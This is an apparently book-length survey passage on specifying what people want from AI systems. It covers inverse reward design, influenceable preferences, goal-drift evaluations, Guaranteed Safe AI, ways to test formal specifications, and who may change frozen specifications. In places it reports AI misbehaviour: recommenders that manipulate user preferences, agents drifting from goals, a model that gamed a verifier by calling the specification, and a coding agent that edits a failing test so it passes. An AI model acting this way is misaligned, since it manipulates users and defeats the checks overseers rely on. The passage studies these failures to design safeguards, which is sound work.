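Suppose the training ground has two equally long routes, one over dirt and one over two squares of grass. The designer can write "grass is bad", which sends the robot over the dirt, or "grass is good", which sends it over the grass. Let β be 1. If each square of grass is really worth −1 point, the dirt route is worth 0 and the grass route −2, so the designer writes "grass is bad" with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e⁻²), or 0.88. If each square is really worth 1 point, the designer writes "grass is bad" with probability e⁰/(e⁰ + e²), or 0.12. A robot that starts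 with equal probabilities for these two values and then reads "grass is bad" should be 88% sure that grass is bad.

Neither route contains lava, so the true weight of lava has no effect on these probabilities. If the robot first thought that lava was equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10-point penalty, it still thinks so after reading Alice's reward, which doesn't mention lava. It expects an average penalty of 5 points for a square of lava, so it accepts a detour with a penalty of 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also make the robot risk-averse, so it would avoid lava even if it thought the penalty was less likely. In their simulations, this approach did substantially better than taking the reward literally, and the robot avoided lava even when the designer had not built a detector for it.

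The robot has to know which environment the designer had in mind, and its initial guesses must include something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that this reward need not be one the designer could have written. A more practical problem is that the robot cannot distinguish lava from gravel. Neither was in the training environment, so a cautious robot may avoid both. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) presents a method that combines separate rewards written for each environment. A reward written for a gravel yard could then give the robot the evidence it needs to decide whether to avoid gravel.

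### Systems that stay uncertain about the goal

Inverse reward design is a way to interpret a reward that somebody has already written, whereas in an assistance game the system keeps learning from the person while it works. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a version called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and an AI system receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The system can do well only by finding out what the human wants, so good play includes questions, explanations and attention to feedback.

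Suppose a user makes an ambiguous request to remove duplicates from a list. The right reading gains the user 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1 because it interrupts. If the system gives its best guess a probability of p, its expected score is 20p − 10 points for acting at once and 9 points for asking first. It should therefore ask unless p is above 95%.

The method can fail because, by the same calculation, a system that is 99% sure of the wrong reading will not ask. Its confidence depends on a model of how people's behaviour reflects their preferences. Dalrymple and colleagues report that many methods for learning rewards are highly sensitive to the assumptions in such models. Even unlimited data usually fits more than one reward function.

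### Preferences that the system can change

Both methods search for a single true reward. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider the case where there isn't one, because people's preferences change and the AI system can change them. They write a person's reward function as R_θ, where θ stands for everything that affects the person's judgement, including beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can alter θ.

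In the main example, Bob does not believe in conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it makes him a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. If he sees nothing for one step, he returns to his original state. Suppose showing him nothing scores 0.

| What the system maximises | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by Bob's initial wishes | Never shows conspiracy theories | Always shows them |
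| Reward by Bob's wishes at each moment | Always shows them: −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 points over ten steps | Always shows them |

A system that follows Bob's current wishes therefore has an incentive to change them. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. A system that follows Bob's initial wishes instead protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might likewise encourage unhealthy thoughts that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

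Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's past, present and future wishes should count. All of them either reward some unwanted influence or are so cautious that in many settings the system may do nothing. Unwanted influence can't always be identified from the rewards alone. A system that plays someone difficult music he gradually comes to love could earn exactly the same rewards as one that changes his tastes in an unwanted way, yet many people would approve of the first.

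Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers in these small examples. The examples show what an objective rewards, but not how often real systems influence people. The ambiguity does occur in practice, as when the evaluators relaxed their proper-noun rule after reading a model's answers. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose wishes count.

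### Agents that drift from a fixed goal

It is easy to confuse a change of goal with an agent drifting from a goal that hasn't changed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured such drift in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, using a simulated investment fund. They gave an agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in, then used news articles and emails from employees and investors to push it towards a competing goal, such as profit.

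The drift score measures how much the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal falls under this pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. With a plain instruction to maximise profit and pressure to reduce emissions, the four agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents.

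When an agent drifts, its behaviour P moves outside the specification S. A check against the original goal can catch this, and the remedy is to hold the agent to the specification. When people change their minds, their intent I moves but P and S do not, so the same check passes even though the specification needs editing.

In a real fund, an agent that drifts from its goal could look like one that correctly accepts a new goal. If the investors who sent the emails had the authority to change the goal, an agent that ignored them might be at fault. Arike and colleagues avoided this problem by making sure no message directly told the agent to change its goal.

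### Guaranteed Safe AI

Another response to the difficulty of capturing everything people want is to specify much less. Dalrymple and colleagues propose fixing limits on the effects an AI system may have and proving that it stays within them. They call this family of methods Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
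- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

This resembles the formula W, S ⊢ R, with the world model as W and the safety specification as R.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A safety specification also has an advantage over many rewards, because a system can satisfy it completely. A system managing a power grid gains nothing by going further once the grid is within its limits, whereas it could always increase a reward that had no upper limit. This reduces the incentive for reward hacking, although some of that incentive returns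 if the system also maximises something else, such as profit, within the limits.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps supports only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, confidence that the system will be safe throughout. A proof that covers ten steps supports about 99%. A system could therefore run for a short time under one proof and shut down unless the verifier approves the next period.

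### Objections to the safety specification

Many critics regard the specification as the weakest part, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this criticism. To check a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, a verifier would need a very detailed model of the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Goodhart's law applies to any measurable proxy for harm. The paper ranks safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything humans might want in every context. Level 2 is a document in ordinary language that an AI system interprets, which is roughly how developers use a constitution.

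Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, replies to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a specification can list the states a particular system must avoid without describing all human preferences. Engineers can also pair an advanced AI system with a simpler backup controller, and verify only that the backup could always return the system to safety. AI tools can search for gaps in the specification. Ammann adds that other approaches to AI safety face the same gap between intent and text, but are less open about it, because people can inspect a formal specification, whereas it is unclear how a constitution turns into behaviour.

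These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. Somebody still has to define safety for the backup controller. Openness helps only if reviewers notice the mistakes, and CLEVER had many faulty specifications even though they were public.

A commenter on Ammann's post, who had attended the workshop where the original paper took shape, objected that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to show that it is necessary. Another asked how anyone would specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Ammann concedes part of this in the post, accepting that natural language is too open for a formal specification of a safe chatbot and recommending the method for systems such as power grids and supply chains.

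A narrow specification can still prevent serious harm. In another comment, one of the paper's authors suggests that a DNA synthesis machine should make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers could try to prove that the machine obeys the list. A biosafety board would still make the harder judgement about which sequences are safe, and the proof would not cover that judgement.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

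The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since mid-2024 in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that it had abandoned a plan to fund specialised AI research because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

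Ammann now directs the programme. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, moves the £18 million intended for specialised AI to tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before, and makes cybersecurity the first application. In that field, formally verified software such as the seL4 operating-system kernel has withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its plan for chatbots and other open-ended systems is no further along than the critics said.

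The revised plan treats the specification as the part that most needs human attention. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme is therefore looking for tools that help people state what they want and that show them edge cases and counterexamples. It also includes research on how the people affected by a system can agree on which risks are acceptable.

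## Tests that show whether a specification says what was meant

Some tools can find edge cases and counterexamples, but none can prove that a specification says what people want. A proof would need a formal statement of their intent, which would be another specification that might be wrong. In *IronSpec*, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues therefore use ideas from software testing to look for places where a specification might differ from its author's intent, and accept that they will miss some.

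### Vacuity checking

A model checker is a program that checks whether a property holds in every possible run of a design. Engineers might give it a design for a memory controller and the property "every request is eventually answered". If a wiring mistake stops requests from reaching the controller, the design still passes, because the controller has no requests to answer.

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM describe an automatic test for such passes in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in Temporal Model Checking* (2001). The tool replaces part of the property, here "is eventually answered", with "false" and runs the model checker again. The new property holds only if no request ever comes. If the design passes this version too, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a request, and engineers can read that run to see how the design responds.

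Beer and colleagues reported that in the first runs on a new hardware design, typically 20% of properties passed vacuously. In their experience, these passes always revealed a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions about the design's environment. Vacuity causes trouble in newer software too. In January 2022, the company Notional Finance found a flaw in a verified blockchain program for handling money. The flaw would have let someone spend the same money twice. Goldweber and colleagues report that part of the program's specification was vacuous and that manual inspection had missed the flaw.

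A property can pass this test and still be too weak. Suppose ten requests arrive and the controller sends a single answer at the end. An answer follows every request, so the property holds non-vacuously, but nine clients may still be waiting. The test also needs a design to run on. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* notes that it is unclear how to define vacuity for a specification before there is a system meant to satisfy it.

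### Feeding wrong outputs to the specification

Mutation testing usually means making small changes to a program to see whether its tests notice. A specification can face a similar test without any program. The tester takes an input with a known correct output, alters the output in several ways, and counts how many of the wrong outputs the specification accepts. For a sorting program and the input [3, 1, 2], four wrong outputs give these results:

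| Wrong output | "In increasing order" | "Same items as the input" | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 2] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 1] | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 2] | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

The order condition alone accepts three of the four wrong outputs, but the two conditions together reject all four. The tester must also try the correct output, [1, 2, 3], because a specification that rejects everything would also reject every wrong output. Goldweber and colleagues give the example of a specification that requires the output to be in order and identical to the input, which rejects the correct answer for every unsorted list.

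*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) automates the procedure for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. For each test, a script makes up to five wrong outputs, for example by dropping an element from a list, and uses the verifier to check whether they satisfy the specification. The specification's completeness score is the share of these wrong outputs that it rejects. Experts had labelled the faulty specification for common elements strong, although an empty list satisfies it. It scored 0.6. For one test with the correct answer [4, 5], it also accepted [4] and [5].

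The script could check 64 of 153 specifications. With a few exceptions, those that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. Some of the exceptions were labelling mistakes. One specification labelled strong was supposed to define the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so it would accept a million for [1, 5, 9].

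The score depends on which inputs and wrong outputs the tester chooses. If the second condition in the table ignored how often each item occurs, the results would be the same, because that fault appears only when an input has repeated items.

### Changing the program or the specification

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) tests a specification by changing the program instead of its output. The tool makes one small edit at a time, such as deleting a statement or swapping two variables, and runs the verifier on the result. If the edited program still satisfies the specification, either the specification is too weak or the edit did not change what the program does.

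The tool produced 118,458 edited programs from 794 originals. On average, a program's specification caught 82% of the edits. Amaral and colleagues then read 284 uncaught edits from 24 files and found five weak specifications. One, for a method that inserts a value into a search tree, required the result to be a valid search tree but didn't require it to contain the new value, so a method that inserts nothing would pass.

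Reading the uncaught edits takes most of the effort. One person read 284 of them in eight hours. Of these, 77 exposed the five weak specifications, 157 left the program's behaviour unchanged, and 50 remained unclear. At that rate, reading all 11,035 uncaught edits in methods that have a postcondition would take about 310 hours. Amaral and colleagues suggest that developers use the tool on each new piece of code as they write it.

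Goldweber and colleagues' tool edits the specification rather than the program. It looks for a stricter specification that the existing program also satisfies, which would show that the original allows behaviour the program never shows. For the common-elements specification, changing "only if" to "if and only if" would be such an edit. A developer then decides whether the original was meant to allow that behaviour. A program that satisfies the original also satisfies any weaker version, so the tool can discard edits that only weaken the specification, which leaves developers fewer false alarms to read. But if the program has the same gap as the specification, for instance because it returns only some of the common elements, it will fail the stricter version and the tool will report nothing.

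### Deriving what should follow and what should not

Developers usually know some facts that should follow from a specification they write. For example, a developer specifying sorting expects the input [1, 6, 7, 2] to produce [1, 2, 6, 7]. Goldweber and colleagues have developers write such expectations as small proofs. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a verifier cannot prove this expectation, but a failed proof may only mean that the verifier needs more help. The developer therefore tries to prove the opposite, that the specification allows an unwanted output such as [1, 42, 100]. If this proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

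Goldweber and colleagues also built an automatic check that warns when a specification, such as the order condition, does not tie a method's output to its input. With these techniques and their edits to specifications, they found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The automatic check catches only common patterns, and the small proofs cover only facts that a developer thinks to write down.

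For a theorem statement, a mathematician can try to prove that the statement is false or that its assumptions contradict each other. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which an AI system had to translate the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and an impossible assumption makes the false conclusion provable. Asking the prover to derive a contradiction from 3ˣ = 5 alone would expose the error. This technique would miss an assumption that is possible but isn't what the author meant.

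Searching for counterexamples takes less effort with random testing. The blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of PBT for Validating Formal Specifications* reports that property-based testing helped find specifications that were too weak in 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code. Random tests can miss rare cases, such as an error that occurs only when two long lists are identical.

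### Translating the specification back into English

These methods require somebody to supply outputs, a program or known facts, but often only the original request in English exists. A direct approach is to show a language model the request and the formal text and ask whether they agree. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards seeing a description of sorting in the formal text.

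The tool claimcheck uses two models to check whether a formal specification matches a request. One translates the formal text into plain English without access to the request, and the other compares this translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array. The formal contract kept positions 0 to length − 2, which the first model described as "all elements except the last one". The second model detected that the request and the translation removed elements from opposite ends.

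Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a request and a formal text. The formal texts were 362 Dafny contracts and theorem statements for the proof assistants Lean (1,296), Isabelle (920) and Rocq (656). Benchmarks like this usually create unfaithful pairs by introducing errors into faithful ones, so a judge could score perfectly by detecting which texts had been edited, without understanding any of them.

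To prevent this, Amster and colleagues also edited 1,029 formal texts without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. These controls make up over half of the 1,854 faithful pairs, so a judge that rejected every edited pair would now accept only 825 faithful pairs, or 44%. Macro recall is the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected. This judge's macro recall would be about 72% even if it rejected every unfaithful pair, and a judge that accepted every pair would score 50%.

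With Claude Haiku 4.5 as translator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, the macro recall in percent was:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One direct question, with a list of harmless edits and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with a judge that also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
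| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The second row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's judge also has the list. Most of claimcheck's advantage over the direct question with the list comes from accepting more faithful texts. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the 665 unfaithful statements, compared with 95.9% for the direct question with the list, so it missed about 77 rather than about 27. Someone who mainly wants to catch bad theorem statements might prefer the direct question with the list and put up with more false alarms.

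Amster and colleagues also changed parts of the tool to find out what helps. When the translator could see the request, macro recall fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points because the tool caught fewer unfaithful texts, which supports the idea that the request biases the translation. Removing the translation step from the version whose judge sees the formal text lowered macro recall by 2.8 to 6.0 points. Leaving some of the benchmark's harmless edits off the list made almost no difference, so the results did not come simply from the list containing the answers.

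Claimcheck's advantage depends on the judge. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker judge, claimcheck scored 18.6 to 25.2 points above the direct question. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, its score in every language was within a point of the score for the direct question with the list. The Gemini comparison used the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal text, so the better version might still have helped Gemini a little. But Gemini with one direct question and the list scored higher than claimcheck with Sonnet in all four languages, so choosing a stronger judge helped more than adding a translation step.

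The benchmark also contains many easy cases. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful statements assert the opposite of the original. Amster and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier comparison, Mathesis, had the reverse result on statements written by models and labelled by hand. The direct question scored 0.85 on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, and back-translation scored 0.65. Mathesis used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, for both methods.

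Back-translation can also preserve an ambiguity. If a contract for removing duplicates keeps one copy of each number, the translator might write "returns the list with duplicates removed". This matches the request word for word, even if the user wanted every copy of a repeated number removed.

### Proving that the program and specification match

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) scores a specification by whether it describes the program exactly. The Dafny verifier must prove that the program satisfies the specification, which is the usual check, and also that the specification allows no output except the program's.

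Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, and its specification says only that the result is at least a. The program satisfies this specification. For the reverse direction, the verifier tries to prove that every result the specification allows equals the program's output. With a = 3 and b = 5, the specification allows 4 but the program returns 5, so the proof fails. The proof would succeed if the specification also required the result to be at least b and to equal one of the two numbers.

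References contain mistakes, so it is useful that the score does not need a reference specification. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny collection were wrong, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. They used the score to build a benchmark of 2,389 problems. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4, solved none of them in four attempts, although it solved 76% of an easier benchmark. That model dates from 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

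Checking for an exact match between program and specification can give the wrong result in two ways. It can pass a specification the user didn't intend. If the program and specification both keep one copy of each duplicated item, they match whether or not the user wanted this. Zeng and colleagues therefore add a step that translates the specification back into English for the user to confirm. The check can also fail a good specification. Someone searching a list for a number may accept any position where it occurs. A faithful specification would allow all of these positions, but the program returns only one, so the two do not match.

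### Asking the user about cases that separate the readings

People who can't read a formal specification can often say whether an example is right. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that uses their answers to choose among programs. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests from the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing. The user answers yes, no or undefined, and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

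A test that p programs pass and f programs fail gets a score equal to the smaller of p and f divided by the larger. Suppose there are ten candidate programs. A test that splits them five to five scores 1, and either answer removes five. A test that splits them nine to one scores 0.11. If each program is equally likely to be the right one, the answer to that test removes only 1.8 programs on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9).

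A request to remove duplicates could mean keeping one copy of each value or dropping every value that appears more than once. The input [1, 2, 3] can't show which the user meant, because both readings leave it unchanged. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the first reading gives [1, 2, 3, 4] and the second gives [1, 3, 4], so asking the user for the expected output settles the question. If the user answers "undefined", as they might for the square root of −4, the specification may be missing a precondition.

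Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 programmers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. Fakhoury and colleagues also simulated users on two sets of programming problems. The share of problems for which the first suggestion was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five answers. The simulated users took their answers from a correct solution and never made mistakes, so real users would probably gain less.

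TiCoder can't reveal a misunderstanding that all its candidates share, because no test separates them on that point. Some tests are also hard for users to judge. Most people can check a list of five numbers, but few could check the expected result of a test that involves a database and several servers.

When a user's answer contradicts a long specification, someone has to find the clause responsible. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits the request into requirements and links each test to one of them. A failed test then points to the clause that needs repair. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system wrote acceptable specifications for 86.6% of tasks in the VERINA benchmark. If the system leaves out a requirement when it splits the request, no test will cover it.

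### Comparing the specification with recorded runs

Engineers can test a specification of an existing system by recording what the system does and checking whether the specification allows each recorded step. The SysMoBench benchmark uses this method as part of its grading of specifications that language models write for real distributed systems. Tolmach and Klaus report that specifications by leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

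One of the systems was Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers using a published protocol called Raft. When asked to specify Etcd's version of Raft, Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. In a specification of another system, ZooKeeper, a model stored the votes a server receives as a set, so old votes stayed alongside new ones. The real code replaces a server's old vote when that server sends a new one. A recorded run in which a server changes its vote could expose the difference.

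Recordings show what a system did, which may not be what people wanted. If ZooKeeper's code had wrongly kept old votes, a specification with the same error would have matched it. Recordings of normal operation also cannot show that a specification is too weak, because a specification that allows everything accepts every recording. Engineers can test for this by altering some recordings, for example by removing an answer to a request, and checking that the specification rejects them.

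Tolmach and Klaus suggest a related test for specifications that a computer can run. The engineer generates many inputs, runs both the specification and the real program on each one, and checks whether the results differ. This covers situations that the recordings may not include, but it also misses any mistake that the specification and the program share.

### When both sides are wrong

Every method here compares the specification with another expression of intent, such as an example, a program, a sentence or a person's answer, and that expression may be wrong. When Lahiri checked Dafny specifications against their tests, a few specifications labelled strong failed because of errors in the tests. Somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. This mistake caused a mismatch that a person could investigate, but the check would have passed if the specification had contained the same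 wrong value.

In *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*, Ji and Xu look for gaps in a specification by comparing it with the code and tests. In a verified project, all three come from the same business requirements. If the code and a test both reflect an intention that the specification omits, the specification probably has a gap. The comparison will not reveal a requirement that is missing from all three.

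*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows how much apparent agreement can come from a shared source. One AI model wrote a specification of the numerical conditions for joining a clinical trial, another wrote a program for the same conditions, and a verifier compared the two. When both models received the same list of conditions extracted from the trial's text, 50 of 52 programs passed at the first attempt. In a redesigned test, each model read the original text itself, and only 59.3% of programs passed when GPT-4.1 mini filled both roles.

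Some of this disagreement came from the instructions, because Maji told one model to read the text literally and the other to infer the clinical purpose. The 59.3% therefore doesn't measure only how consistently a model reads the same text. Still, the 50 passes could not have revealed an error in the shared list. One weaker model passed in the redesigned test by having its program call the specification, so the verifier was comparing the specification with itself.

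### Detecting change by running a test again

Repeating one of these tests a year later with the same materials will usually give the same result. A repeated test can reveal a change in the goal or the surroundings only if something it uses has been updated:

| Method | New material that could reveal a change |
|---|---|
| Vacuity check | An updated design or model of the surroundings, in which a condition no longer occurs |
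| Mutation | New examples of correct outputs |
| Known consequences | New facts that people expect to follow |
| Back-translation | A newly written statement of what people want |
| Equivalence score | A changed program, though the score says nothing about the goal |
| Questions to users | New answers |
| Recorded runs | New recordings |

New recordings are most useful for detecting changes in a system's surroundings. If the zoo turnstile's damping wears out, they will show pushes 500 milliseconds apart, which the original assumptions rule out. They are less useful for detecting a new goal. Recordings from the clinic's booking program would show that patients still book in-person visits, but not that the clinic now wants to offer video appointments.

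Asking people again is the most direct way to detect a new goal, but the questions must give them a way to express it. TiCoder asks about cases where its candidate programs behave differently. If it generated new candidates from the clinic's original request, none of them would include video appointments, so it would never ask about them.

The clinic could instead translate each clause into English and ask staff whether they still want it. Suppose 11 of its 100 clauses are out of date, as in the earlier calculation. If staff read 20 clauses chosen at random, they have a 93% chance of seeing at least one that is out of date, but on average they would see only about two of the 11. The clinic would also need to ask them what is missing, because no existing clause mentions video appointments.

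## Who may change a frozen specification, and when

*Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification that requires a user's session to expire after 30 minutes, while a coding agent has written 60 into the program. Suppose a test checks the limit and fails. The agent can correct the program or change the 30 in the test to 60. If it changes the test, the test passes and the mistake stays in the program.

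Now suppose the company has decided that sessions should last an hour. Changing the test from 30 to 60 is then right, because the old test would reject the program that people want. The edit is the same in both cases, but it is right only if somebody entitled to choose the limit has chosen 60.

A specification goes out of date if nobody may change it. But if people may change it whenever work fails, it no longer checks anything. In the set notation used earlier, suppose somebody replaces S with S ∪ P after every failure, so that the specification also accepts whatever the program does. Then P ⊆ S holds for every program, so a pass carries no information.

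Coding agents do not seem to rewrite existing tests unusually often in real projects. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits add or modify test files, compared with 13% of other commits, but this counts new tests and edits together. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese and Salzano, 2026) counted them separately in 114,134 changes merged into 391 Java projects. When an agent had helped, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times as high, but the odds of modifying tests were about a quarter lower and the odds of deleting them were a quarter to a half lower. These figures exclude edits that reviewers rejected and do not show whether the accepted edits were justified. A new test can also enforce a mistake if the agent writes it to expect the wrong value, such as 60 minutes.

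### Versions, reasons and links

The simplest safeguard is to number each version of a specification and record who changed it, when and why. With numbered versions, "the program passes version 3" stays true after version 4 appears. Recording the reason lets later readers judge the change. If somebody raised a limit from 30 to 60 minutes, "users were losing half-finished orders" explains why, whereas "changed 30 to 60" could equally describe a cover-up. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues found that the change records in public projects are mostly agent-drafted descriptions of what changed rather than why.

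Links from each clause to its tests and code help people find everything that a change affects. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes an order system that uses the status "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for orders that close because nobody paid in time. Adding a separate "expired" status is a seemingly small edit that can cause problems elsewhere. Old records may not show which of the two happened, older client software may not recognise the new status, and a payment may arrive after an order has expired. Two agents working in parallel from different versions of the definition can each write code that is correct on its own but fails when combined.

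Scheduled reviews catch clauses that nobody has complained about. Events such as a new law, an alarm about an environment assumption, or a switch to new equipment, like the move from Ariane 4 to Ariane 5, should also trigger a review before the next scheduled one.

### Separate authority

Records and links do not stop someone whose work has failed from inventing a plausible reason to change the specification. Organisations therefore often separate the people or agents who do the work from those who may change the specification. For example, the agent that wrote the session code could propose a limit of 60 minutes, but a product manager would have to approve it.

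Wang and Liu argue that this separation matters more as agents multiply. A company can start a hundred more agents in minutes, but it can't as quickly add people able to judge a change and accept its remaining risk. They also warn against counting approvals, since five approvals mean little if one manager can overrule all five people. A safety officer has independent authority if nobody can normally set aside their refusal. In Wang and Liu's example, the people responsible for orders and for payments may both have to accept the new status. Their framework is a theory that still needs testing. In practice, separation gives no protection if a manager approves every request without reading it.

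### Change procedures fixed in advance

People can also agree on the rules for a change before anyone knows whose work will benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which makes it slow to improve an AI model. With a predetermined change control plan, it can make certain changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, and the current version from August 2025 keeps them:

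- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance that each must reach.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each change, and sets the acceptance criteria beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks, and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

The FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so a manufacturer can't relax the plan's criteria on its own after an update fails them. The manufacturer may abandon the update, but releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan, and the FDA could then seize the product or seek an injunction. Because a plan that allowed every change would restrict nothing, the FDA's draft guidance for medical devices in general, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, limits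 a plan to "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated".

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report an update made under such a plan. Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scans, while version 2 also considers a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1, and both versions had to meet the same minimum standards. The researchers ran both on the same 300 patients:

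| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without the disease whom it correctly ruled out | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. Both also include zero, so the results are good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but not that it helped. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

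If each update only had to stay within 10 points of the previous version, three updates that each lost 4 points could all pass and together lose 12. Comparing every update with the version the FDA authorised would prevent this, and fixed minimum standards limit the total loss. The FDA's procedure lets the product change while the test stays frozen, so the test can go out of date. Fibresolve's test uses records from 300 patients, collected between 2005 and 2018. Reusing them makes the comparison between versions fair, but it cannot show how either version performs on patients and scanners that have changed since then.

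These plans were still uncommon when the FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised that year (16.7%) had one.

### How developers use specifications with coding agents

Most software has no regulator to enforce a procedure. In specification-driven development, developers and coding agents write a specification in ordinary language, and agents then write the program from it. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for this way of working, and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 36,890 specification files from 266 active public projects. The interviewees were volunteers and one tool accounts for 78% of the files, so the study is better evidence of which practices exist than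 of how common they are.

People mostly write specifications for new features and skip them for small tasks and bug fixes. One interviewee said that an urgent repair leaves "no time for spec-driven development". If the repair changes the session limit, the old specification no longer matches the program.

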